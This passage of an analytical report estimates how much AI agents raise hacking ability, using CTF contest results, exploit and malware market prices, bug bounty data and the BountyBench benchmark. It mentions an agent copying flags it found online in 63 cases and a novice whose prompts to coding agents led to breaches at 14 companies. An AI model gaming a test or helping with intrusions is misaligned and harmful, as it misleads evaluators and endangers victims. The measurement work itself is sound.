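"People are the bottleneck" is a fair summary for these players, 41% of whom had never entered a CTF, but it does not necessarily hold for all hackers or all agents. The second-place result came from the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, and each agent had up to three attempts per challenge. With the same model as the best agent, the weakest solved only three of the 17 challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* also reports that people helped the best agent solve two of the five challenges it had failed. Its developers gave it occasional hints, and the resulting total of 5,700 points would have won the contest. In one of the two challenges, the agent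 had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a screen on a machine without one. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the code instead.

The developers already knew where the agent had failed before this rerun, so it was not a fair entry. It still suggests that novices do best by leaving the agent alone, as RAND did in its retest with Claude Code, and that experts can help when the agent gets stuck.

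### From "AI vs Humans" to DEF CON 2026

In March 2025, Palisade Research and Hack The Box held a 20-challenge contest called "AI vs Humans". *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) reports that four of the seven agents evaluated solved 19 challenges, and that the best finished 20th. That put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but only in the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. The challenges were mostly cryptography and reverse engineering, which suit an agent working on its own machine.

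The same agent then came 859th of 8,129 teams in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger and more varied event. Shapira takes the contrast as a sign that the mix of challenges matters a lot. But Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, whose company built the agent, report in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that they switched it off after three of the 72 hours, when it was in 22nd place. The final rank therefore understates the agent's ability, though 22nd place may overstate it, since agents tend to score early. In another 2025 contest, Anthropic found that Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached fourth place. It solved two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Claude solved no challenges in that year's DEF CON qualifier.

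By spring 2026, agents had changed the easier contests. At BSidesSF in 2025, only one team came close to solving everything. A year later 16 teams did, and the top ten had automated the whole process. Include Security's tester, who had come fifth alone in 2025, estimated that the same unaided effort would have earned about 75th place in 2026.

Beginners' results also changed. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of picoCTF records. Before 2025, between 20% and 26% of active first-time players usually solved at least one hard challenge. In 2026, nearly half did. The median time before any team solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to five, and the top 50 teams all finished with full marks. The study didn't observe who used AI, and the challenges change each year, so their difficulty may vary. Even so, such an abrupt change across beginners,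 school teams and leaders is hard to explain without AI.

In harder contests, agents working alone had not caught up with the best teams by the middle of the year. *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026) reports that an AI entrant placed 18th in the general division at the July final of Codegate, a South Korean hacking competition. According to the same article, skilful combination of several AI models decided the winner, so the AI entrant lost to people who were also using AI.

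DEF CON 2026 is less informative about uplift because its scores don't show how much of the work agents did for any team, and the teams differed in size. Georgia Tech reports that the team Blue Water won the August final with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797. Blue Water combined players from six groups, and one Brazilian team had roughly 73 participants in the May qualifier, according to CloudLabs' *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026).

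### Who chooses to use AI

The clearest evidence of self-selection comes from Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, in which teams registered separate accounts for their agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 54 teams had such accounts, including 17 of the top 25. The agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, so agents may not be the reason those teams ranked highly. People may have submitted other flags that agents found, but strong teams probably also adopted agents sooner.

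How much could this distort a comparison like NeuroGrid's? Suppose AI has no effect whatsoever. Strong teams solve 40% of the challenges and weak teams 5%. Strong teams make up 60% of the entrants with AI but only 10% of those without:

with AI: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%

without AI: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%

The ratio in this example is 3.1, almost the same as NeuroGrid's 3.2, even though AI has contributed nothing. The example's proportions are deliberately lopsided, and NeuroGrid's actual proportions are unknown. Hack The Box controlled only the tasks, although it describes the event as a controlled comparison.

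Self-selection matters much less when an agent works alone. If Claude Code can place third in a university contest without help, that result doesn't depend on its user's talent. It is a reasonable first estimate of what a novice could achieve by giving the same agent the same task and leaving it to run. The agent's rank still depends on who else entered, so it can't be assumed to hold in another contest.

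Contests with separate divisions could provide a better control group for teams that mix people and AI. UMassCTF (2026) offered identical challenges in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one for players who wanted the traditional experience. KalmarCTF let teams declare themselves light users of language models. As sylvie (2026) points out, its humans-only scoreboard carried no prizes, so teams had little reason to lie. Teams still choose their division. Researchers could partly correct for this self-selection by comparing each team's result with its own record from before agents became common, or remove it by persuading teams to accept random assignment.

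### From contests to real attackers

A difference between contests and crime raises the estimate of uplift only if it favours teams with AI over teams without. Every contest challenge has a solution and the server confirms it at once, which almost certainly favours teams with AI. An agent can try one idea after another until a flag appears, and it loses little by following a false lead. Someone examining a real company's systems doesn't know whether a usable flaw exists, and may have to search millions of lines of code. Include Security's testers find that telling real flaws from false alarms still takes human judgement, whereas a CTF server does it automatically.

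In Jeopardy contests, as in RAND's trial, nobody defends the target, so agents lose nothing by being noisy. In the 2026 picoCTF logs, Kearns and colleagues found automated scans and bursts of wrong flags submitted faster than a person could type them. Attack-and-defence contests are closer to real conditions. At the DEF CON final, teams that found a stolen flag in recorded network traffic could win back some of the points they had lost to the theft.

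Old puzzles may also help agents more than people, because a model may have seen their published solutions in training. Shapira cites the CTFusion study, in which agents solved 14.4% of a public set of past challenges but only 6.3% of new ones in live contests. Some of that drop may reflect harder challenges. The logs of an agent that the researchers gave web search are clearer evidence, because they contain 63 cases of the agent copying a flag it had found online. This bias is serious for tests built from past contests and much smaller for live ones, although easy new challenges often resemble old ones.

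Other biases lower the estimate. One is hidden AI use by supposedly human teams, which has the same effect in trials, but contests are harder to supervise. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* bans even AI autocompletion, but an organiser can't see what an online player has open on a second computer. At BSidesSF in 2025, nearly half the players in the room seemed to have ChatGPT open.

Organisers increasingly write challenges that are hard for models. The organisers of a Singapore event told one finalist that they had worked hard to keep Claude from solving the challenges easily (uzyn, 2026, *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals*). Companies don't design their software to be hard for models, so agents may do better on ordinary flaws than on these challenges. The human baseline is also unusual, because people who enter CTFs for fun have often practised for years. A would-be criminal who has never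 used a command line has more to gain from an agent than they do.

NeuroGrid's results are also a year old and predate the two models that broke into AISI's better-secured network. In competitions where agents already solve every challenge, as the leading picoCTF teams now do, scores can't measure further improvement.

For professional criminals, the most important thing hacking competitions leave out may be scale. A CTF team scores each flag only once, even if it could easily repeat the attack. A criminal can use one working exploit or good piece of malware against thousands of victims, and agents that handle each victim separately would multiply the damage without solving any new problems.

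## Market prices of exploits and malware

People who buy exploits to use them pay for what an exploit does and how long they expect it to keep working, whereas CTF competitions award points regardless of whether anyone could make money from the flaw. All else being equal, coding agents should lower exploit prices, but the highest published prices have risen over the past decade.

### The cost to break

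In 2002, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's strength by its "cost to break", the least anyone would have to spend to find a new way in. A public reward can put bounds on that cost. If a firm offers $10,000 for a new flaw and nobody comes forward, the cost is presumably more than $10,000. If somebody claims the money, the cost was probably no higher than that. The method works only if enough capable people hear of the offer, trust the firm and have no better buyer for the same flaw.

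In 2006, Rainer Böhme compared kinds of vulnerability markets, partly by how much information each would reveal. Exploit derivatives are contracts that pay out if somebody breaks a given product before a set date, so anyone could infer the product's expected security from the contract's current price. Brokers reveal little because they keep their deals secret. Unfortunately for measurement, much of a market in derivatives never developed, and most of the prices we have come from brokers.

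Criminal forums also provide price data. For a 2017 study, Luca Allodi collected prices first-hand in a Russian cybercrime market. Exploits there cost about as much as legitimate bug-hunting programmes paid for vulnerabilities, or more. Allodi also found a strong correlation between trading activity around an exploit and its use in real attacks. This suggests that underground markets have some connection with what attackers later do, although popular attacks may also drive the trade.

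### Offers, asking prices and sales

A broker's offer is the most it says it will pay for an exploit that meets all its requirements. An asking price is what a seller hopes to get. Only a sale shows what price a buyer and seller agreed on, and sales rarely become public.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) lists about 150 prices from news reports, leaked documents and court records. AI research agents compiled it, and at least one of its headline comparisons is misleading, so it is best used as a guide to older sources. Its examples show that the same exploit can attract very different prices. One US agency offered the researcher Charlie Miller $10,000 for a Linux exploit, and another offered $80,000 on condition that it worked on a particular version. He eventually sold it for $50,000. In leaked emails from the Italian spyware firm Hacking Team,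 sellers lowered their prices from $150,000 to $95,000 for a Windows exploit and from $100,000 to $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit.

There seems to be no reliable way to convert offers into sale prices. The catalogue estimates that brokers pay 30–70% of their advertised maximum. But *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, quotes a vulnerability research firm whose prices were three to five times those on the public list of Zerodium, then the best-known broker. Those may be the prices the firm charged its customers, which would include its profit.

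The best-documented recent sale comes from a criminal case. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Peter Williams stole at least eight exploit components from his employer and sold them to a Russian broker. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and Williams received $1.3 million. SecurityWeek reported that court documents suggest the buyer was Operation Zero, a firm that had publicly offered up to $20 million for a way into a phone. The catalogue puts that offer at 124 times what Operation Zero paid, based on a price of about $162,000 per exploit ($1.3 million divided by eight).

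That comparison is wrong, for reasons that matter for any price series. The $20 million was for a complete exploit chain that takes over a phone without any action by its owner, while Williams sold components. His contracts also promised further payments for support, and their full value comes to $500,000 per component. Williams had stolen the components, so he had no research costs and could accept far less than a team that spends a year developing exploits. His sale is therefore weak evidence of what exploits cost to develop.

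### What brokers have offered

The longest series of published offers is for iPhone exploits. The main entries are below. Those for 2024 come from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, which surveys public price lists, and the rest come from the catalogue.

| Year | Broker | Target | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone, remote chain | $500,000, or $1 million in a temporary promotion |
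| 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, no action by the victim | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android, no action by the victim | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android, no action by the victim | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone, no action by the victim | $5–7 million |

An increase from $1 million in 2015 to $5–7 million in 2024 is growth of 20–24% a year. In a 2022 study of exploit brokers, Dellago, Simpson and Woods measured a steeper rise of about 44% a year across published price lists. At either rate, prices were rising well before coding agents were any use for this kind of work.

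The $20 million offers deserve the least weight, because a broker gets a lot of publicity from advertising such a sum and pays nothing unless somebody supplies the exploit. Operation Zero made one of these offers in September 2023, and TechCrunch reported another from a new start-up in August 2025.

Top offers are also a poor guide to the prices of ordinary exploits. Ablon and Bogart found that most exploits on the government market sold for $50,000–$100,000, some sold for $150,000–$300,000, and even complete iPhone exploit chains rarely reached $1 million. Phone chains are the hardest products to make, so their price could keep rising while easier products got cheaper.

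The bigger problem is that the series stops before the period we most want to know about, for which there are no public broker prices. When TrendAI compiled the public lists in early 2026, Crowdfense's prices were still those of 2024, and Zerodium's were of historical interest only. Neither list can show the effect of the agents that solved RAND's hacking challenges in April 2026. Crowdfense may have left its list alone because the market hadn't moved, or because it negotiates in private.

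### What sellers ask underground

Underground listings are more recent, though less reliable. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted 547 advertisements to buy or sell exploits on criminal forums and Telegram channels between January 2023 and September 2024. Exploits for remote code execution, which let an attacker remotely run programs on someone else's machine, averaged about $100,000. Brokers were offering close to that for office firewall exploits and far more for phone exploits.

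Another Russian firm, BI.ZONE, studied advertisements for zero-day exploits from January to October 2026. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) reports that 34% were for remote code execution and 27% were for gaining higher privileges on a machine the attacker had already entered. Of the offers, 32% targeted Microsoft products and 15% targeted WordPress, mostly through third-party plugins. Some deals closed in under six hours.

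These figures are sellers' claims, and the researchers give no independent confirmation that the exploits work. Sellers claimed in only a quarter of the advertisements that the exploit worked on current versions of the software. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77% of the flaws on offer never received a public description. Some of those must be real flaws that remain secret, and others probably don't exist.

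The terms of sale can affect an exploit's price as much as the flaw does. The catalogue records a 2024 advertisement on a criminal forum for an exploit in Fortinet's remote-access software, at about $30,000, or $60,000 for exclusive rights. The broker Crowdfense was offering up to $100,000 for a Fortinet exploit. The seller may have had no way to reach the broker, or the exploit may not have been good enough to pass the broker's tests. At the low end of the market, Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026) records an asking price of $11,000 in May for a flaw in an unnamed product with about 1,000 vulnerable systems online, or about $11 per system.

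### Why a price does not identify uplift

The price of an exploit falls when vulnerabilities become cheaper to find, but rises when the product is better protected, when there are more buyers, or when buyers want to do more with exploits. A price change reflects the combined effect of these factors, so their individual effects can't be separated using the price alone.

Suppose breaking into a phone takes two flaws and an expert needs six months to find each, for a total of 12 months of work. Agents then halve the time per flaw, but the phone's maker adds protections that force attackers to find four. The work still takes 12 months (4 × 3), whereas without agents it would have taken 24. If the price follows cost, it will stay flat even though agents have doubled the expert's productivity, which is a large uplift.

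Price does not have to follow cost, either. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, write the price of a security finding as a function of five things:

P = f(usefulness to the buyer, scarcity, exclusivity, legal risk, available substitutes)

The cost of production limits the number of sellers but doesn't set the price by itself. An exploit that an agent produces for a few thousand dollars could still sell for a million if few other people have one.

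Comparing products on the same list at the same time avoids some of these difficulties. Crowdfense offered $100,000 for remote code execution on Cisco or Fortinet edge devices, the firewalls and routers between a company's network and the internet. It offered 50 to 70 times as much for an iPhone chain. Although TrendAI considers edge devices underpriced for the strategic access they provide, a low price is what we would expect if plenty of people can make these exploits, so Schechter's measure seems to work quite well here. Differences in demand make other prices on the list harder to interpret. Crowdfense offered $1.5 million for a desktop Chrome chain and $300,000 for a Firefox one. Chrome may well be harder to break, but it also has many more users for the buyers to spy on.

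Economists usually separate changes in supply from changes in demand by looking at quantities as well as prices. If agents made exploits easier to produce, sales should rise while prices fall. Growing demand would raise both, and better protection would raise prices and reduce sales. Nobody publishes the number of exploits sold. The nearest substitute is the number of zero-days that defenders catch in use. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that this number rose from 78 in 2024 to 90 in 2025, which is within its usual range. The count depends partly on how hard defenders look.

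### The life of an exploit

Prices can also fall because exploits stop working sooner. An exploit is an asset that earns its owner something each year until somebody else finds the flaw and the maker patches it. Let v be its value per year of use, r the discount rate (how much less a dollar is worth if it comes a year later) and h the yearly rate at which such exploits are lost. Value received t years from now is worth less by a factor of e^(−rt), and the exploit has survived that long with probability e^(−ht). Adding up v × e^(−(r + h)t) over all future time gives

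value = v ÷ (r + h)

If h is constant, the expected life is 1/h. Ablon and Bogart found an average life of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure, which makes h about 0.145. With a discount rate of 5%, the exploit is worth

v ÷ (0.05 + 0.145) ≈ 5.13v

If its expected life falls to one year, h becomes 1 (which means a 63% chance of losing it within the first year), and the value is

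v ÷ (0.05 + 1) ≈ 0.95v

So the price a buyer should be willing to pay has fallen by about 81%, although no attacker has become any more skilled.

| Expected life | Loss rate h | Value in years of use | Change from 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 0.145 | 5.13 | |
| 3 years | 0.333 | 2.61 | −49% |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.95 | −81% |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.49 | −90% |

A shorter expected life can lower an exploit's price while making access more expensive for the buyer. If a year of use is worth $200,000, the price falls from about $1.03 million to $190,000, which could be mistaken for a sign that exploits had become five times easier to make. But the price per year of expected access rises from $149,000 to $190,000, partly because distant benefits were discounted in the long-lived exploit's price. The buyer also needs a new exploit nearly seven times as often.

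A constant loss rate fits RAND's data fairly well. At that rate, a quarter of exploits with an average life of 6.9 years would be gone within 2.0 years and a quarter would last beyond 9.6. Ablon and Bogart found 1.5 and 9.5 years.

The 6.9-year figure may never have been typical. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes RAND's dataset as small and potentially idiosyncratic. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, put the average shelf life at closer to one year and the maximum at three. The example's two cases therefore both date from around 2017, so informed people could have disagreed more than fivefold about the value of the same exploit before AI had any influence. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that 6.9 years almost certainly overstates how long an exploit lasts in 2026.

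BI.ZONE's study allows a rough estimate, from 2026, of how long advertised flaws stay secret. If sellers posted their advertisements at a steady pace over the ten months, and 23% of the flaws were public by the end, the loss rate is about 0.66 a year and the expected remaining life is about a year and a half. Any advertised flaws that don't exist can never become public, so the real ones may become public faster. A forum seller who describes a flaw to strangers also probably loses it sooner than a careful government supplier would. The estimate is much closer to Brown's figure than to RAND's, but it comes from a different market and can't show that AI shortened the life of flaws.

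### Half-days and the top of the market

d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, gives a name to exploits that AI has put at risk in this way. A half-day is technically a zero-day, but it lies in software that advanced models examine so heavily that its owner should expect to lose it soon. d'Antoine, writing for the security firm Margin Research, expects the most popular products to attract the most scrutiny. These are also the products for which brokers pay most.

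Half-days carry other risks for buyers. Customers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying for it, so they may find that they or a rival already own it. The AI tools that helped to find the flaw may belong to a third party the customer doesn't trust. Some customers may also delay buying because they expect a model to soon give them all the exploits they need. d'Antoine expects the market to swing quickly between too many exploits and too few. If it does, a single year's prices would be weak evidence of the trend.

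Payment terms might be more informative than prices. In 2013 Hacking Team bought a Flash exploit in three monthly payments of 50%, 25% and 25%, presumably so that it could stop paying if the flaw became public. If buyers now expect exploits to stop working sooner, sellers should have to accept more of the price in later instalments. Lower production costs alone would give buyers no particular reason to change the schedule.

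In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek draws the opposite lesson from prices and argues that vulnerability discovery is not becoming a commodity. Vlcek's company, AISLE, sells AI vulnerability discovery. Vlcek concedes that shallow flaws and exploits for already disclosed flaws have lost most of their value. Everyone who asks the same few public models a generic question gets the same answers, so nobody can keep those findings exclusive. Vlcek argues that the flaws such questions miss become more valuable, and points to top prices that rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and $7–9 million "today".

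The prices support less than Vlcek concludes from them. The figures for "today" match Crowdfense's 2024 price list, so the whole rise happened before the agents in question existed. Better phone security would explain it without AI. The prices are also for different products, since the $2.5 million was for an Android exploit and the $9 million for an exploit chain delivered by text message. Vlcek also compares the top offers with the "tens of thousands of dollars" that brokers paid for serious exploits a decade ago, but that was roughly the price of an ordinary exploit at the time.

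A better argument in the article rests on AISLE's result that different analysis engines, run on the same code, produced findings that barely overlapped. If that holds generally, a flaw that one agent finds may stay secret for quite a while even when others are searching, and d'Antoine's half-days would be less common than they seem.

Researchers could measure this with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one agent finds 50 genuine flaws in a program, another working independently finds 40, and two flaws appear in both sets. The second agent has found 4% of the first one's flaws. If it has also found about 4% of all the flaws within reach of such agents, there are around 1,000 of them:

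50 × 40 ÷ 2 = 1,000

Patching the 88 flaws that the two agents found would leave more than 900. If the overlap were 35, the estimate would be only 57, and patching the flaws they found would leave the next attacker almost nothing to find. The method overestimates the total if the agents specialise in different kinds of flaw, but repeating it with each new generation of models would show whether exploits are getting harder to keep usable, without anyone having to buy one.

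Pesoli and colleagues expect prices to diverge, with unverified reports of possible flaws becoming nearly worthless, well-documented reports that the software's maker can act on gaining value, and exploit chains that work reliably against real targets remaining a separate, expensive product. They agree with Vlcek that prices at the top of the market won't fall to the cost of running a model. But they think the shortage is increasingly in checking and fixing flaws, while Vlcek rejects the idea that the important work has moved on from finding them.

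Both accounts depend on complete chains staying scarce, which now looks less certain. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that the company XBOW combined three Chrome flaws into a working chain on Windows in six days. Google has fixed all three. Because a skilled team did this, it is stronger evidence that models help experts than that they help novices. If such chains become routine, the $1.5 million that Crowdfense offered for a desktop Chrome chain should be among the first prices to fall.

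### Buying instead of building

Beginners don't buy phone exploits. The relevant prices for them and for ordinary criminals are those of ready-made malware, stolen access and exploits for old flaws. Demand for exploits for old flaws is steady. Trend Micro, TrendAI's parent company, studied underground activity from January 2023 to January 2026 and found that 31% of the exploits people were looking for targeted flaws already in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

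Ready-made malware is cheap. Bunny Loader, the rented product behind many of Rapid7's 2025 malware cases, sold for $250 when the security firm Zscaler described it in 2023. In 2025, the cheapest subscription to the widely used infostealer Lumma cost about $250 a month. These prices roughly cap the uplift from an agent that only reproduces what is already for sale. If it writes a novice an infostealer no better than the rented one, it saves the novice about $250 a month.

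The ceiling is approximate, because renting has drawbacks besides the fee. The buyer has to find a seller, risk being swindled and trust a criminal with the details of the operation. Antivirus companies also study popular malware closely, so a new program that an agent writes for a novice may go undetected for longer than a cheap rental. The value of that advantage depends on whether the agent's malware does escape detection, which we can't infer from its price.

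Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) covers 530 threads selling access to company networks on five criminal forums in the second half of 2025. The average asking price was $113,275, up from $2,726 a year earlier. Taken at face value, the price of access rose about fortyfold over a period when agents were expected to make break-ins easier.

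Most of the rise comes from a change in the sample. Rapid7 had added two forums, DarkForums and RAMP, and DarkForums had by far the highest prices. The average on RAMP was about $6,400. If every forum except DarkForums had averaged that much, the DarkForums average would have to be around $260,000 to produce the overall figure. A handful of extremely high asking prices could do that, so a median would have been much more informative. On the forums that Rapid7 had also covered the year before, prices rose sixfold on Exploit and fell by half on BreachForums. RAMP's average largely reflects the prices asked by two sellers, who posted 79% of its threads.

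RAMP's $6,400 is probably the most useful of these figures to compare with the cost of an agent. It bought access to an organisation with an average claimed revenue of about $440 million. That is a minor expense for a ransomware gang, so an agent that breaks in for less would save little on each victim. An agent could matter more by providing access to companies that nobody is selling access to, since 530 threads in six months is few compared with the number of companies worth extorting.

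RAND's weakest grade of attacker has a budget of $1,000, which would rent malware for a few months but not buy access to a company at RAMP's average price. RAMP also admits members by invitation only. The beginner whose vague prompts to Claude and Codex led to breaches at 14 companies would have paid about $90,000 for access to that many at RAMP's average price, though the victims may have been smaller and therefore cheaper. By this comparison, agents help novices more with breaking in than with obtaining malware to install afterwards.

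Agents could also help novices indirectly, by helping the malware authors who sell to them. An author who works twice as fast may lower the rent, or may charge the same for malware that steals more and changes more often. Only a lower rent would appear in price data. To detect better malware at the same price, researchers would need to track what $250 buys, for instance by testing each year's cheapest infostealer against the same set of defences.

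## Bug bounties and tests scored in dollars

Unlike most exploit brokers, many software makers publish what they pay for reports of flaws. Google has also let researchers study its records of the reports it received and what it paid for them. Adding up the bounties on the flaws a coding agent finds therefore seems a convenient way to measure its ability in dollars, but the total depends on what makers choose to pay for. Any profit figure also depends on which costs we subtract.

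### What a bounty measures

A bounty shows what a report is worth to the software's maker, which can be very different from what the flaw is worth to an attacker. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010, though a flaw that let outsiders run programs on Google's servers was presumably about as dangerous before the increase as after it. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that the programme's rewards had hardly changed since 2013, and that Google's reviewers also adjust each payment for the quality of the report, which makes no difference to an attacker.

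A bounty can be very different from what a flaw is worth to an attacker. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes reports of leaked private keys that earned nothing because reviewers demanded proof of exploitation, which would have required the researchers to carry out a real attack. Makers also pay only for the first valid report of a flaw, so a second finder gets nothing, even though an attacker can still use the flaw until the maker patches it.

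Oyama and colleagues use a model in which researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaw. The product's maker pays a bounty if a researcher wins, but if an attacker wins, the maker suffers the damage and the attacker collects an illicit gain. The bounty, the damage and the gain are separate amounts, so a maker with a great deal to lose can still offer a small bounty if enough researchers will work for it. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes do for the few kinds of flaw the brokers want.

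### How people respond to higher pay

If reports rise after agents become available, we need to know how much they might have risen anyway. Google's 2024 increase gives a baseline from a period when few bounty hunters had useful AI tools. Wang and colleagues counted distinct, confirmed vulnerabilities from January 2023 to December 2024, 957 in all, from 487 researchers. They then calculated the elasticity of supply:

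elasticity = percentage change in bugs per month ÷ percentage change in average reward paid

| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 |

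Google's monthly payout almost quadrupled, from about $53,000 to $202,000, and the number of bugs it received rose 37%. Each additional bug cost Google about $11,500, because it also paid more for the bugs it would have received at the old rates. The number of high-merit bugs rose far more, tripling, but there were so few that the elasticity could plausibly be anything from 0.36 to 5.39. Two Google programmes that did not change their reward tables received 11% more bugs over the same period, so part of the overall rise may not have been due to pay.

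At an elasticity of 0.21, rewards would have to rise to nearly six times their current level to double the supply of bugs through pay alone. If the number of confirmed bugs in a programme doubles while rewards stay the same, something other than money is probably responsible. A rise only in high-merit reports would be weaker evidence that AI is responsible, because higher rewards alone have tripled the number of those reports before.

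We can also estimate what a given gain in productivity should do to the count. Suppose an agent halves the time a hunter needs per bug. The same hours now yield twice as many bugs. Each hour also pays twice as much, which should attract about 20% more hours if effort responds as it did in 2024:

2 × 1.2 = 2.4

So if AI had doubled hunters' productivity, we would expect a programme's confirmed bugs to rise roughly 2.4-fold at constant rewards. The estimate assumes that the extra hours are as productive as the old ones and that bugs don't run out. The second assumption is doubtful, since Google's high-merit bugs tapered off in late 2025, possibly because people had already found the easier ones.

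Higher pay did not noticeably raise the number of first-time reporters in 2024. The extra bugs from newcomers came from a small, very productive group. In 2025, the number of newcomers did grow, as did the number who found a real bug within six months. We would expect this if AI tools had made it easier for novices to start, but Wang and colleagues say it could also be a delayed response to the higher rewards. Google also added AI products to one of its other programmes that year, which gave people new things to search.

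### Why report counts mislead

The figures above cover confirmed bugs, but most reports to Google never lead to a confirmed bug. Language models have greatly widened the gap between reports and confirmed bugs, because writing a plausible report now takes almost no effort. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, reported a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks, according to Oyama and colleagues.

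Suppose a programme used to receive 100 reports a week, ten of them valid, and now receives 434. If 20 are now valid, hunters are finding twice as many flaws, even though the valid share has dropped from 10% to under 5%. If ten are valid, AI has only made more work for the reviewers. The number of reports is the same in both cases and the valid share falls in both, so neither figure alone shows whether hunters are finding more flaws. We need the number of distinct valid flaws, preferably by severity.

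The best-known bounty to end because of low-quality reports is the one for curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. According to LWN, its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026. Yet he also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The same tools had produced both the good and the bad reports, so a count of reports would not have distinguished between them.

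Attempts to stop the flood of reports also distort the data. Oyama and colleagues list rules that platforms and programmes have introduced, such as deposits, mandatory demonstrations and daily limits. The Node.js programme on the platform HackerOne blocks newcomers without a track record. A fall in first-time reporters after such a rule doesn't show what novices can do. Attackers face none of these rules. In the base case of Oyama and colleagues' model, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine, so attackers win the race more often. Fewer bounty reports can therefore coincide with more successful attacks.

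Rankings have similar problems. XBOW, a company that makes an AI hacking tool, reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard after reporting 285 vulnerabilities, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. The leaderboard ranks reputation, which depends on how many reports someone submits and what share the programmes accept. *milestone announcements by young ai applications startups*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, says XBOW had earned less than $40,000 since February 2024. If both figures cover the same work, that is at most about $140 per vulnerability, less than a tenth of Google's average reward before the increase. XBOW showed that an agent could produce many valid reports, but makers would not pay much for most of them.

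### BountyBench

Researchers can avoid junk reports by testing agents on flaws for which software makers have already paid bounties. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) did this in *BountyBench*, using 25 real open-source systems and 40 flaws whose finders had received between $10 and $30,485. They set up a working copy of each system, with its servers and databases, and wrote an exploit and a patch for every flaw to confirm that it was real and fixable. They then made three tasks from each flaw.

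In the Detect task, the agent receives the code and a running copy of the system, but no hint of what is wrong, and must write a program that demonstrates a flaw. The scorer runs this program against the vulnerable version and against versions in which known flaws have been fixed. If the program works on the vulnerable version but fails on a fixed one, the agent must have found the flaw that the fix removed. The agent can also succeed by visibly breaking the system, such as by making the server unavailable.

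In the Exploit task, the agent is told about the flaw and must use it to achieve a specified result. One of the systems, a platform called Lunary, let a user delete another user's project, so the scorer checks whether a particular project is gone. In the Patch task, the agent must change the code so that the benchmark's own exploit stops working and everything else works as before.

The best results from 2025, with up to three attempts per task, were as follows.

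| Task | Best agent | Success | Value in bounties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | $3,720 |
| Exploit | Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | – |
| Patch | OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 90% | $14,422 |

These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. In these tests, agents were much worse at finding a flaw than at using one that had been described to them, and they did better as the researchers gave them more information. An attacker who starts from a published flaw faces something closer to the Exploit task.

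Bug bounties give BountyBench a natural price for finding and repairing flaws, but hardly for exploiting them, the step that most resembles an attack. Software makers pay people to report flaws and sometimes to fix them, but the Exploit task corresponds to reproducing a report, which makers do themselves.

The totals also depend heavily on a few large bounties. The best Detect result came from five flaws worth an average of $744 each, while the single flaw with the $30,485 bounty was worth about eight times as much as all five together. An agent could therefore improve a lot with little change in its dollar score, or its score could jump because of one lucky find. The Detect score can also miss real flaws that aren't on the list. An agent's program for such a flaw works just as well on the fixed versions, so the agent gets no credit unless the program also breaks something the scorer monitors.

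### SCONE-bench

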